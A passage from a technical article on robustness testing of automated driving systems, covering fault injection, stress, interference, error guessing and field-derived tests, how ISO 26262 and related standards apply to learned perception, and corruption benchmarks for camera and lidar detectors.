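# Fault injection, stress, interference, error-guessing and field-derived tests of perception and planning in automated driving

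## The driving system under test and the five families of robustness test

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within stated conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, which engineers call the operational design domain (ODD). Robustness tests examine how the system behaves when a part breaks, when data arrive degraded or late, or when traffic and weather reach the edge of the ODD. Five families of test, all named in automotive safety standards, serve this purpose: fault injection, stress tests, interference resistance tests, error guessing and field-derived tests. Carmakers already used these tests on conventional electronics, such as brake and engine controllers, but an ADS is harder to test because it relies on neural networks for much of what it does. Developers produce a neural network's behaviour by fitting a large set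 of numbers, its weights, to example data rather than by writing rules.

### From camera frame to brake command

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design of an automated driving system as a chain of separate modules. When a car approaches a crossing as a pedestrian steps off the kerb, for example, the camera's chip turns light into an array of pixel values. A detector, usually a neural network, processes the array and outputs a box around the pedestrian with a class and a confidence score. Later software typically discards boxes that score below a threshold. A tracker links the box to boxes from earlier frames, which gives the pedestrian's speed and direction, and a localisation module works out where the car is on a map. These steps make up perception, and their main product is the object list, which records what is on the road, where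 it is and how it is moving. Prediction then extends each track several seconds into the future, planning chooses the car's path and speed, and control converts them into steering, throttle and brake commands. In many vehicles, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and radar also feed the chain.

The split lets engineers debug or replace one module at a time, but it also loses information. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that the planner may work from a delayed or simplified description that omits details in the original images. For example, a box marking a pedestrian on the object list does not record that the pedestrian is looking at a phone.

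End-to-end systems are a response to this. They replace some or all of the chain with a learned system trained on the final driving task. The term covers different designs. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) gives the example of CIL, a network that maps an image, measurements of the car's state and a high-level command directly to a driving action, without producing an object list. UniAD, which Guan and colleagues treat as a turning point, keeps detection, tracking, mapping and prediction, but organises them around the final plan. Some networks output steering and throttle, while others output waypoints for a separate controller to follow. Among products on the road, Nebot and Berrio Perez name version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (2024), in which, by their account, a single network replaced everything from camera input to actuation.

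A tester can read and alter data at every interface between modules, and an end-to-end network has fewer such interfaces.

### Fault, error and failure

Suppose mud covers part of the camera's lens, so the car does not detect a pedestrian hidden by the mud and brakes late. The mud is the fault, or cause. The pedestrian's absence from the object list is the error, a wrong state inside the system. The late braking is the failure, wrong behaviour at the output. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. It describes a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, so someone has to decide how far back to trace the causes.

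Whether an event is called a fault or a failure also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. When the detector outputs no box for a pedestrian, this is a failure of the detector and an external fault for the planner. Avižienis and colleagues describe in general terms how one component's failure becomes the next one's external fault. One study may therefore report a "perception failure" and another a "perception fault" when both mean the same missed pedestrian.

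Many faults never change how the vehicle drives. Mud at the edge of a camera lens is dormant until a pedestrian walks into the part of the view it covers. Even then, the tracker may carry the pedestrian's box across a few frames without a detection, or the lidar may supply the missing object. Testers say an error is masked when it disappears before it affects the vehicle's behaviour. In the opposite case, silent data corruption, the program produces a wrong result without crashing or raising an alarm. An object list that omits the pedestrian looks like the object list of an empty road, so a safety mechanism (a function that detects or tolerates faults and keeps the system in a safe state) has nothing obvious to react to.

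How long a fault lasts matters as much as what it is. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, give driving examples of the usual three classes:

- A permanent fault stays until someone repairs or replaces the part, as with a processor damaged by overheating.
- A transient fault occurs briefly and is hard to reproduce, as when electromagnetic interference flips a bit in the sensor data.
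- An intermittent fault comes and goes, as with a lidar connector that loses contact only at certain temperatures.

FAME's *Fault* (2025), an entry in a European taxonomy of automated mobility, adds that an intermittent fault can mean that a component is about to fail permanently. Mud on a lens counts as a permanent fault in this sense until somebody wipes it off. Usage varies, however. Avižienis and colleagues use "intermittent" for both transient hardware faults and hard-to-reproduce software bugs, because the two look alike from outside.

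How long a disturbance persists affects what a test measures. In the simulations of Nascimento and colleagues, an intermittent disturbance with a probability of 10% is drawn at random again in every processing cycle, about every 14.5 milliseconds, so nearly every run contains many short disturbances. A permanent disturbance with the same probability is drawn only once, at the start of the run, so about nine runs in ten contain no disturbance. Any comparison of the two collision rates has to account for this difference.

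### Malfunction and insufficiency

In the cases so far, something was wrong with the equipment. A detector with a clean lens, intact weights and correct arithmetic can also miss the pedestrian because its training data held too few people carrying large umbrellas. Safety engineers call this an insufficiency, meaning that the function runs as its developers built it but is not good enough for the scene. In a malfunction, the function departs from what they built. Classical functional safety deals with malfunctions, and the *Certified Tester Automotive Software Tester (CT-AuT) Syllabus* (Bongard, Dussa-Zieger and colleagues, 2025), the industry's training standard for testers, defines the field's subject as hazards from malfunctioning behaviour.

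In both cases, the planner receives an object list with the same gap. Nascimento and colleagues list poor generalisation by the network, degraded input and synchronisation errors between components as possible causes of a missed detection, and all of them leave this gap. But they need different remedies. Two identical computers that check each other will catch a flipped bit in one of them, but not the mistake over the umbrella, which both copies of the network make. Avižienis and colleagues state the general rule that identical channels protect against hardware faults, which occur independently in each channel, while reproducible design faults require channels of different design.

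The muddy lens falls between the two classes. The electronics work and the network runs as trained, but it was not trained on such images. Whether the resulting missed detection counts as a malfunction of the camera or an insufficiency of the detector depends largely on whether the specification covers dirt.

### Five ways to test one pedestrian detector

**Fault injection** means deliberately introducing a fault or error and observing what the system does. A tester might flip one bit in one of the detector's weights, run the detector on recorded images, and compare its boxes with those from a golden run, which uses the same images without the fault. The tester then checks whether the detector still finds a pedestrian in the images and, if it doesn't, whether any safety mechanism raises an alarm. Bongard and colleagues distinguish faults in external components (a sensor that sends implausible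 values), in interfaces (a short circuit, a lost message) and in the application itself.

In a **stress test**, the tester pushes load or operating conditions to the specified limit or past it, without deliberately breaking anything. For example, the test may use a crossing with eighty pedestrians, the last light of dusk that the ODD allows, or a processor already busy with other tasks. The aim is to find the point at which the detector starts to miss people or deliver its bounding boxes too late. Stress tests also reveal faults that stay hidden in ordinary use. Avižienis and colleagues mention timing and synchronisation problems that appear only above a certain load.

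An **interference resistance test** checks whether the system operates correctly while outside signals disturb its sensors or electronics. To test the detector, a tester might place a strong radio transmitter near the camera cable or point headlights into the lens. This can resemble fault injection, in which the tester introduces a known error, such as a bit flip, and observes its effects. With the transmitter, however, the tester knows only the field strength outside, so the test must also establish whether any error arises inside.

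In **error guessing**, testers use their experience to predict where a system will fail. Someone who has worked with detectors for years will suspect that they have trouble with wheelchairs, people half hidden behind parked vans, and life-size figures on advertisements. *4.4.1 Error Guessing*, a set of study notes on software testing, describes a methodical version, in which testers list likely mistakes and failures from past projects and failure data, then design a test for each. TMAP's *Error Guessing (EG)*, a page from a published testing method, warns that the technique gives no certainty about coverage. Coverage is the share of a defined set of faults or conditions that the tests have exercised, and an expert's list is too open-ended to provide such a set.

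A **field-derived test** is based on events in real operation. For example, a safety driver may have taken over because the car did not slow for a pedestrian at dusk. The tester can replay the recorded images to the detector, or rebuild the scene in a simulator and vary the pedestrian's speed and clothing. The original situation is realistic because it happened, but the method covers only events that some vehicle has already encountered and that left a usable record.

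The five families overlap because fault injection, stress and interference are defined by what the tester does to the system, while error guessing and field-derived testing are defined by where the idea for the test came from. For example, a fault injection test that puts mud on the lens is also error guessing if an engineer thought of the fault herself, or field-derived if she took it from a maintenance report.

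### Where a disturbance can enter

A tester can simulate mud on a camera by putting it on a real lens, altering the pixel values, or removing a pedestrian from the object list. *AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) presents an early tool that can inject faults at several points in the driving system. It connects to CARLA, an open driving simulator, and to a network that turns camera images into driving commands. It can alter the image before it reaches the network, add noise to the network's weights, corrupt the command before it reaches the vehicle, or delay and drop messages. Nascimento and colleagues inject faults only at the interface between perception and the software that plans and controls. They delete real vehicles from the object list, add invented ones, shift or rotate positions, blank out a whole region, or deliver old information.

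| Point of entry | What the tester changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Weather, light or objects in the real or simulated world | Fog or rain over the crossing |
| Sensor | Lens, chip, mounting or power supply | An insect on the lens; a damaged chip that loses part of the image |
| Input data | Pixel values between camera and network | Jha and colleagues intercept and modify the image |
| Weights and computation | Stored numbers or intermediate results | A flipped bit, or a bit stuck at one value |
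| Object list | Entries that perception passes on | Nascimento and colleagues delete a vehicle or add a phantom |
| Timing | Age, order or arrival of data | A frozen object list that the planner treats as current |
| Commands | Steering, throttle or brake values | A corrupted brake command |

Mud on a real lens produces a realistic image, but the result applies only to that camera and detector. Deleting an entry from the object list works with any perception system and needs no model of mud, optics or pixels. It measures how sensitive the planner is to a missed object, but not how often mud would cause one. A network that goes straight from image to command has no list to edit. If a network outputs detections only as a by-product of training, editing them may not change the plan.

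A fault model states precisely what is corrupted, where, when, how strongly and for how long, so choosing the point of entry is only part of it. Studies can use the same word, such as "delay", for very different faults. In the *AVFI* experiments by Jha and colleagues, the simulator runs at 15 frames per second, so a delay of 30 frames puts 2 seconds between decision and action. A car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres in that time. Nascimento and colleagues delay the perception data by about 0.29 or 0.58 seconds, or 4 and 8 metres at the same speed. The increase in traffic violations after a 2-second delay is unsurprising, and we can learn little from it about the delays that an overloaded computer would cause.

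### Open and closed loop

In an open-loop test, the inputs do not depend on the system's outputs. For example, the tester plays recorded images to the detector and counts the pedestrians it misses. In a closed-loop test, what Bongard and colleagues call an environment model computes the next input from the system's output. If the car brakes, the next image shows the crossing from slightly further away than if it had not braked. Only a closed-loop test can show whether missing a pedestrian in three frames makes the car brake late.

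Open-loop tests are cheap to run and easy to repeat. They are often adequate for testing a detector on its own, but they suit planners much less well. A planner's open-loop score is usually the distance between its path and the recorded human driver's path. Guan and colleagues note that this score often fails to capture collision avoidance or recovery from the planner's own mistakes. If a planner drifts slightly to the left, the test doesn't show the consequences, because the next recorded image still shows the road from the human driver's position.

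A hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) test is a closed-loop test with the real onboard computer or sensor connected to a simulated world. According to Bongard and colleagues, a typical rig includes an adjustable power supply and a fault insertion unit that imitates broken cables and short circuits. Unlike a pure simulation, the rig has to run in real time, so the tester cannot pause it to inspect a strange result.

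### What counts as a wrong answer

Suppose a hand-written rule applies the brakes when the time to collision falls below a set value. A tester tries values just above and just below the limit and knows what should happen in each case. More generally, Bongard and colleagues describe how testers split a requirement into statements that each cover one behaviour, write at least one test for each statement, and report the share of statements covered. The requirement "detect every pedestrian" is hard to test this way because nobody can write down which arrays of pixel values show a pedestrian. If somebody could, there would be little reason to train a network. The training images serve as a substitute for the specification, and they leave out whatever their collectors did not come across.

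Detectors make some errors even on clean data. Suppose one misses 2 pedestrians in 100 through a clean lens and 3 in 100 through a dirty one. A single miss through the dirty lens doesn't show that the dirt caused it, so the tester needs to compare miss rates over many runs. Nascimento and colleagues point out that averages can also hide particular failures and their consequences. The miss rate is the same whether the missed pedestrians are distant figures on the far pavement or children in the road at night.

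Testers call a source of correct expected results an oracle. Where they lack one, they can compare two versions of the same function and treat one as a stand-in, which Bongard and colleagues call a pseudo-oracle. In fault injection, the undisturbed golden run serves as the stand-in. Comparing against it shows what the fault changed, but not whether the change was for the worse. If the undisturbed detector missed a pedestrian and the disturbed one finds her, the comparison still flags a deviation. Human labels are a better guide for images, because the pedestrian is still on the road after a tester adds fog to the picture. If the fog is so thick that no human could see her, however, it is no longer clear that a miss should count against the network.

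Planning often has no single right answer. Either braking early or steering wide of the pedestrian may be fine, and a hard stop may be safe for her but dangerous for the cyclist behind. Avižienis and colleagues noted in 2004 that failures can be "subjective and disputable" and that people may recognise some only from their consequences. Many closed-loop studies therefore judge the outcome of the drive. Jha and colleagues count completed missions, traffic violations per kilometre and accidents per kilometre. They also measure the time from the injection of a fault to the first violation, which is how long a safety mechanism would have had to step in. Nascimento and colleagues record collisions and, because a near miss would otherwise score the same as a comfortable pass, the smallest distance between the car and the nearest other vehicle.

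## What safety standards ask for and which methods carry over to learned functions

The five families of test come from ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, first published in 2011 and revised in 2018. Part 4, on system-level development, contains the most relevant lists of test methods. ISO wrote the standard for electronics and programmed software, where engineers specify a function, build it and check the result against the specification. A learned pedestrian detector has no complete specification, so only some of the methods carry over to it unchanged.

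### Integrity levels

Early in a project, a team of experts lists the hazards that a malfunction could cause, such as failing to brake for a pedestrian or braking hard on an empty motorway. The team rates each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the situation arises and how well the people involved could still avert the harm. These ratings determine the hazard's automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A for the lowest demands to D for the highest. Hazards rated below ASIL A need only ordinary quality management.

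An ASIL applies to a safety goal and the requirements that follow from it, not to the whole product. Bongard and colleagues note that requirements with different ASILs can therefore need very different amounts of testing on the same product. A component that implements several requirements takes the highest ASIL among them. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) gives an example of how engineers can limit the work. If only the position of a detector's boxes matters for safety, the class labels do not need the same rigour.

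### What the tables list, and for what purpose

Part 4 of ISO (2018) divides integration into three steps: joining hardware and software, assembling the elements into a complete system, and installing the system in the vehicle. Each step has its own test goals, with a table of methods for each goal.

The system-level table for safety mechanisms lists fault injection, error guessing and field-derived tests. The tester has to show that these mechanisms work correctly, accurately and on time, and cover the failure modes they are meant to catch. A separate table for robustness lists stress and interference tests, along with resource usage tests, which measure, for example, power consumption and data bus load.

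| Method | Evidence for | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault injection | Safety mechanisms | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Error guessing | Safety mechanisms | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Field-derived test | Safety mechanisms | o | + | ++ | ++ |
| Resource usage test | Robustness | o | + | ++ | ++ |
| Stress test | Robustness | o | + | ++ | ++ |
| Interference resistance test | Robustness | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |

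Two plus signs mean "highly recommended", one means "recommended", and "o" means ISO makes no recommendation for or against. The grades in the table are for the system level and differ somewhat at the other steps. At the vehicle level, for example, ISO highly recommends interference tests only for ASIL C and D.

ISO's reason for fault injection is that safety mechanisms do nothing in normal operation, so a tester has to create a fault to see them act. Suppose a monitor compares the camera's object list with the lidar data and stops the car when the two disagree. A fault injection test for this table would delete a pedestrian from the camera's list and check that the monitor reacts in time. By contrast, an experiment that flips bits in the detector and counts missed pedestrians measures how well the detector tolerates faults without a safety mechanism. Its result can show that a mechanism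 is necessary, but it is no evidence that a particular mechanism works.

The same monitor must also not raise false alarms, for example when rain adds noise to the lidar data. A lower threshold for disagreement catches more injected faults but causes more needless stops. Testers therefore have to use the same threshold for the fault injection and robustness tests, or each set may pass at a threshold that would fail the other.

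ISO's explanations of the methods show their origin in conventional electronics. The examples of stress are heavy bus loads, electrical and mechanical shocks, humidity and extreme temperatures. ISO treats interference resistance as a special case of stress testing and mentions electromagnetic compatibility and electrostatic discharge. None of the examples concerns the content of camera images. A crossing with eighty pedestrians fits the general wording, "high demands from the environment", but the tester has to decide whether a crowded image counts as a load.

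According to ISO, error guessing is effective if the tester has experience with similar systems, a condition that is hard to meet when the network design is new. ISO explains field-derived tests in a single line that adds little to the name. Another table also lists both methods as ways to find test cases for any integration test, and there ISO highly recommends analysing field experience from ASIL B upwards.

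### Required and recommended

According to Bongard and colleagues, testers generally read the grades to mean that they must apply a highly recommended method, and should apply a recommended one or give a reason for leaving it out. This strict reading holds only for methods without alternatives. Rows that share a number and differ by a letter, such as 1a and 1b, are alternatives, and the tester chooses a suitable combination and justifies it. Every method in the tables for safety mechanisms and robustness is an alternative of this kind. ISO also accepts methods from outside the tables if the tester can justify them.

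A company can develop an ASIL D braking function in accordance with ISO 26262 without any error-guessing tests, if it can justify the methods it used instead. The company can't use the standard's recommendation grades to choose between methods at ASIL D, because the standard highly recommends every method in its system-level table for safety mechanisms.

Whether the evidence is required also depends on the ASIL. The system-level clause on safety mechanisms applies to "ASIL (A), (B), (C), and D". In ISO's convention, brackets around a level mean that the clause is only a recommendation at that level, so this one is mandatory only at ASIL D. The corresponding vehicle-level clause is also mandatory at some levels below D, and the system-level clause on robustness is mandatory at all four levels.

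Research papers do not always keep these distinctions. *From Safety Analyses to Experimental Validation of Automotive Embedded Systems* describes ISO 26262 as requiring fault injection from the very early phases of development. The 2018 edition of Part 4 mentions fault injection at the design stage in a table note, which says that simulations and prototypes can be used for it.

### Which software tests carry over

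Part 6 of ISO 26262 covers software. Salay and Czarnecki, at the University of Waterloo, assessed how far each of the 83 software methods in its 2011 edition applies to machine learning. They analysed the text of the standard and ran no experiments. They assume that machine learning produces single components within a conventional architecture, and they exclude end-to-end systems that go from sensor input to actuator command.

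They see two obstacles. Nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like, and nobody can read a neural network's weights the way a reviewer reads code. To measure the damage, they gave each method m a value C(m) of 1 if it remains usable in the presence of an obstacle and 0 if not. They weighted it by its grade R(m, a) at ASIL a, which is 2 for highly recommended and 1 for recommended:

S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

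If a table contains one highly recommended and two recommended methods, for example, the total weight is 4, and losing the highly recommended one brings the score down to 0.5. Averaged over the four levels, the scores were:

| Situation | Verification (inspection, proof and similar) | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but readable | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Specification, but not readable | 0.26 | 0.97 |

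An unreadable network hardly limits testing, because a tester can work with inputs and outputs alone. A missing specification limits it much more, ruling out about half of the weighted test methods. A neural pedestrian detector has both problems, and Salay and Czarnecki do not score that combination. Their score also treats every method as either usable or unusable, although their detailed assessments of the five methods for testing a software unit are less clear-cut.

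**Interface tests and resource usage tests** apply directly to learned functions. A detector takes in images and returns boxes, each in a specified format. The tester can check these formats and measure memory use and computing time without knowing how the network recognises people.

**Requirements-based tests** apply only as far as a partial specification exists.

**Fault injection** applies to learned functions, but the form of the fault depends on the type of model. For neural networks, Salay and Czarnecki suggest randomly altering the weights after training. They note that similar changes during training are a known way to make a network generalise better, so the timing matters. A fault model also needs to specify the kind of random change, because slight noise on every weight and one flipped bit in one weight need not have the same effect.

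**Back-to-back tests** do not apply to trained networks, in their view. In conventional development, engineers often design a controller as an executable model, turn it into code, and check that the two respond alike. A trained network has no such model behind it. This view seems a little too strict, because developers often compress a trained network before loading it onto the car's computer, and comparing the compressed version with the original is much the same kind of test.

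Part 6 lists four methods for deriving test cases: analysis of requirements, equivalence classes (groups of inputs that the software should treat alike), boundary values and error guessing. Salay and Czarnecki consider all four applicable given a partial specification, and use them to set requirements for the whole data set, including the training images. An engineer who suspects trouble with wheelchairs would then ask for wheelchair users in both the training and the test images. This is sensible, but it makes the test less independent, because the detector will probably do well on the cases the engineer thought of and the test will still omit those she overlooked.

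### Partial specifications

A partial specification is a rule that must hold for all inputs but does not determine every output. Salay and Czarnecki offer a sufficient condition for a pedestrian (a standing figure with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head) and a necessary one (less than eight feet tall). The sufficient condition does not cover a person in a wheelchair. It also has what they call a grounding problem, because software applying it to pixels would have to recognise legs and arms, which are no easier to specify than pedestrians.

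Rules about change avoid much of this difficulty. If F is the classifier, I an image and g an operation such as adding snow, an invariant states that

F(g(I)) = F(I)

The classifier's answer must not change when it starts to snow. The tester can check this without defining a pedestrian. Where the output should change in a known way, the rule becomes F(g(I)) = g′(F(I)). For example, if the tester shifts the image to the right, the detector's boxes must move right by the same distance. Salay and Czarnecki call this an equivariant.

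Many disturbances in robustness tests fit this form, so testers can write the invariant into a specification as a pass criterion. The invariant no longer applies when snow hides the pedestrian completely. A detector that misses the pedestrian both with and without snow also satisfies it, so testers still need labelled images.

Salay and Czarnecki also propose that developers program any safety function they can specify completely. They argue that "detect obstacles within 10 meters" can be specified completely, given suitable sensors and signal processing, but "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" cannot. A programmed obstacle detector can then run beside the learned pedestrian detector as a safety mechanism. Testers can examine the pair as ISO intended, by making the learned detector miss a person and checking that the programmed one still reports an obstacle.

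### Every failure on the test set

Part 6 requires unit tests to demonstrate the specified functionality. Salay and Czarnecki conclude that, at every ASIL, each failure on the test set "is serious and must be carefully assessed". They argue that engineers accept a very low rate of random hardware failures because they cannot eliminate them, whereas software errors on known inputs are repeatable and a programmer can remove each one.

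This argument is weaker for learned functions. If a detector misses 2 pedestrians in 100, a test set with 10,000 pedestrians produces 200 failures. If the tester repeats the set under 50 faults and weather conditions and the miss rate does not fall, there are at least 10,000 failures. Developers can retrain the network on the images it got wrong, but this may cause new mistakes elsewhere, and the images used for retraining can no longer serve as an independent test.

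Elsewhere in the same report, Salay and Czarnecki allow a maximum error rate, set by the ASIL and the safety requirements, rather than demanding zero failures. Where training cannot reach that rate, they turn to the architecture, for example to redundant classifiers. Together, the two passages mean that someone has to examine the failures and judge their consequences even when the overall rate is acceptable. In large injection campaigns, this is realistic only if testers can group failures by how dangerous they are.

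They also want testers to check the reason for each result. A detector that reports a pedestrian because it recognises the zebra crossing passes the test but may miss the same person on a road without markings. Checking the reason requires some insight into the network, so the difficulty of interpreting the network does affect testing here, despite the score of 0.97.

### Standards for insufficiency and for AI

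ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a flipped bit. ISO 21448, published in 2022 under the name "safety of the intended functionality", deals with insufficiencies, such as an inability to handle low sun or an unfamiliar umbrella. Salay and Czarnecki, working from the 2018 draft, describe it as extending the analysis to foreseeable misuse and to the limits of sensors and algorithms, including learned ones. The draft suggested types of limitation that testers could use as triggers in scenarios, and techniques for vehicle-level and field tests, but it had no counterpart to the software development requirements in Part 6 of ISO 26262.

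UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, centres on the safety case, which is a documented argument that the evidence adequately covers the hazards. ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification from 2025, covers the design, verification and validation of whole automated driving systems.

The document closest to learned perception is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It covers insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements in production vehicles, so its scope includes a muddy lens, a wrongly trained network and a flipped bit. It discusses fault models, metrics, thresholds and how to classify errors by their effect on safety. It uses the phrase "restricting the occurrence" of insufficient outputs, which fits learned functions better than the assumption that developers can remove every known error.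 But it focuses on principles of machine learning and omits the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks, so testers cannot use it to determine how many weights to corrupt.

*ISO 26262*, a web page by the testing-tool supplier LDRA, reports that a third edition of the standard is in development, with no release date. The training standard by Bongard and colleagues, updated in April 2025, still relies on the 2018 edition.

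### Designing an injection campaign

In ISO's description of fault injection, the tester introduces faults at runtime through a special test interface in the software or through specially prepared hardware. At the system level, ISO considers this valid only for simple fault models, such as a component pin stuck at one value. For faults inside a chip, such as soft errors, it refers to more detailed methods in Part 11, on semiconductors. The explanations in Part 4's tables do not specify how many faults to inject, at which moments of a drive, or when to stop.

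Piper, Winter and colleagues complain of this "very limited guidance" in *On the Effective Use of Fault Injection for the Assessment of AUTOSAR*. AUTOSAR is a common software architecture for car controllers, with built-in mechanisms that check, among other things, whether tasks run on time. They argue that a fault model should represent faults that really occur. They found that earlier studies mostly used bit flips and corrupted data values, which represent timing faults and complex software faults poorly. They injected faults into a commercial implementation of the timing monitor and found a real deficiency, which the supplier acknowledged and fixed. Fault injection can therefore be useful despite the standard's lack of detail, but the result depends heavily on which faults the tester chooses.

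According to *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025), testers have to define the type, location and time of each fault themselves, and they end up with either too few representative cases or an unlimited number of possible ones. For example, a neural-network detector with 25 million 32-bit weights has 800 million bits that could flip, and testing each flip on 1,000 images would take 800 billion runs. The paper proposes using a language model to derive fault cases from the written safety requirements, then running them on a hardware-in-the-loop rig.

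An older paper, *Fault Injection in the Automotive Standard ISO 26262* (Pintard and colleagues, 2013), proposes injecting faults into design models before the software exists and using the results to select targets for injection into the finished implementation. As Piper and colleagues describe the approach, engineers assume that a function in the model fails in a certain way and trace the effect on the rest of the system. In a driving system, they might assume in turn that the object list is empty, half a second old, or missing one vehicle. They would then inject delays to test any check the design already has for old lists. If nothing in the design would detect a missing vehicle, they know before any experiment that a safety mechanism is lacking.

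## Offline experiments with degraded camera, lidar and radar data

In these open-loop experiments, a tester degrades recorded sensor data by a known amount and runs the perception software on the result. The original labels still apply, so testers can reuse one recording for hundreds of combinations of fault and severity, without waiting for conditions such as snow.

### From photographs to driving data

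Offline experiments with degraded sensor data usually follow a template from image classification. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 kinds of corruption, at five severities each, to photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Three are noise, four are blur, four are weather and lighting, and four are "digital" faults such as JPEG compression. They ask developers not to train on these corruptions, because the aim is to test how a network performs on kinds of damage that were not in its training data.

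*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) applied the 15 corruptions to object detection, including on street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. Lidar needed its own set of corruptions because a point cloud has no pixels to blur. *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) applied 25 corruptions at six severities to 7,481 scenes and ran eight detectors on the resulting 1.1 million test cases. *Robo3D* (2023) also covers lidar, with missing beams, incomplete echoes and crosstalk from other lidars. The RoboBEV benchmark tests networks that combine several cameras into a bird's-eye view, a map of the surroundings seen from above. *MultiCorrupt* (2024) corrupts camera and lidar data for networks that fuse the two.

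Scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare. *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2024), a survey, mentions a benchmark with 27 corruptions that leaves out camera noise for lidar-only detectors. The omission is reasonable, but it means a lidar-only detector's average score covers different faults from a fusion network's.

Most of the fusion studies use nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 twenty-second scenes from Boston and Singapore. The recording car had six cameras, a 32-beam lidar and five radars. The fusion experiments described below corrupt only the camera and lidar data, so they don't measure the effect of degraded radar, although engineers often rely on radar in fog. A tester could corrupt radar data in the same way by deleting detections or adding false ones.

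### Measuring the loss

Detection studies mostly report average precision (AP). Precision is the share of reported boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. AP averages precision over the range of recall, and mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over object classes.

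Michaelis and colleagues average the score P over all corruptions c and severities s, then divide by the score on clean images:

mPC = average of P(c, s) over all c and s

rPC = mPC / P(clean)

Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, scored 36.4 AP on clean Cityscapes images and 12.2 on corrupted ones, so it retained about a third of its performance. The same network scored 28.5 and 14.7 when trained only on street images repainted in the textures of random paintings, retaining 51.5%. When trained on both original and repainted images, it scored 36.3 and 17.2, retaining 47.4%. The percentage retained can mislead, because it was highest for the network trained only on repainted images, which scored lower than the network trained on both kinds on clean and corrupted images alike.

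Hendrycks and Dietterich count errors instead, and divide by the errors of AlexNet, an older network, to allow for the fact that some corruptions are harder than others. For one corruption, the corruption error is

CE = Σ E(s) / Σ E_AlexNet(s)

summed over the five severities. The mean corruption error (mCE) averages this over the 15 corruptions. A relative version first subtracts each network's error on clean images.

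Suppose the old network gets 40% of clean images wrong, and 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90% at the five levels of fog. A new one gets 20% of clean images wrong, and 30, 40, 55, 70 and 85% in fog. The fog errors sum to 350 for the old network and 280 for the new one, so the new network's corruption error is 280/350 = 80%. Fog added 150 points to the old network's errors (350 − 5 × 40) and 180 to the new one's (280 − 5 × 20), so the relative corruption error is 180/150 = 120%. The new network makes fewer mistakes in fog, but fog raises its error rate by more than it raised the old network's.

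ResNet-50, a much more accurate network than AlexNet, had an mCE of 76.7% but a relative mCE of 105%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness had barely changed between the two networks. The absolute error rate in fog matters more than the relative figure for the safety of a given car, but the relative figure helps engineers decide whether to work on fog or on the detector in general.

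Hendrycks and Dietterich's formal definition weights each corruption by how often it occurs in the real world, but the benchmark average weights all 15 equally, so elastic distortion counts as much as snow. An rPC of 33% therefore does not predict how a car would perform over a winter.

### Camera faults

*RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020) probably has the most complete published library of realistic camera failures. It lists how a camera's lens, body, colour filter, image sensor and image processor can each fail, and how each failure affects the picture. The accompanying Python code reproduces the failures in 130 configurations. Ceccarelli and Secci ran six detectors on street images from the KITTI dataset. On clean images, the detectors' average precision (AP) for cars was between 86 and 90% for 2D bounding boxes.

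To simulate noise, the library adds a random value to each pixel, and the standard deviation, from 0.2 to 5, sets the severity. AP fell gradually as the noise increased. However, the size of the change to the pixels is a poor guide to the harm. Michaelis and colleagues found that impulse noise did drastic damage even though it alters only a few pixels. Fog and brightness changes did less damage, although they alter the whole picture, and they leave local structure intact.

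For blur, the library replaces each pixel with the average of an i × i square around it, with i from 1 to 25. At i = 10, none of the six detectors scored above 60%, although a person could still make out the cars.

Ceccarelli and Secci simulated broken pixels by blackening 1, 50, 200 or 500 pixels or drawing black lines across the image. This had little effect, lowering AP from 88 to 84% in the worst case. Faults in the image processor did far more harm. When it failed to remove the coloured fringes that a lens leaves around objects, one detector's AP fell from 87 to 23% at the milder of the two levels tested.

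The library simulates dirt and water on the lens by laying photographs of dirt or drops over the image. Every detector scored at least 74% with each of the 36 dirt overlays. One detector's score ranged from 21 to 87% across five rain overlays, so a result for "rain on the lens" depends heavily on which picture of raindrops the tester chose.

Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, use masks taken from real soiled lenses. If I is the image and M is a mask with the value 1 where there is dirt and 0 elsewhere, the soiled image is

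I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + G_σ ∗ (I ⊙ M)

The symbol ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and G_σ ∗ blurs with a Gaussian filter of width σ. The clean part stays unchanged and the soiled part becomes blurred. Severity depends on σ and on how much of the image the mask covers. As written, the formula also darkens the inner edge of each patch and brightens the area just outside it, because the filter mixes the patch with the zeros around it. A network might respond to that rim as well as to the missing detail.

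### Fog and snow

Foggy Cityscapes adds synthetic fog to Cityscapes images and sets its density with an attenuation coefficient β. A fraction e^(−βd) of the light from an object at distance d reaches the camera. At 50 metres, that is 78% for β = 0.005 per metre, 61% for 0.01 and 37% for 0.02. Michaelis and colleagues found that their standard detector retained 83, 69 and 51% of its fog-free score at these three levels.

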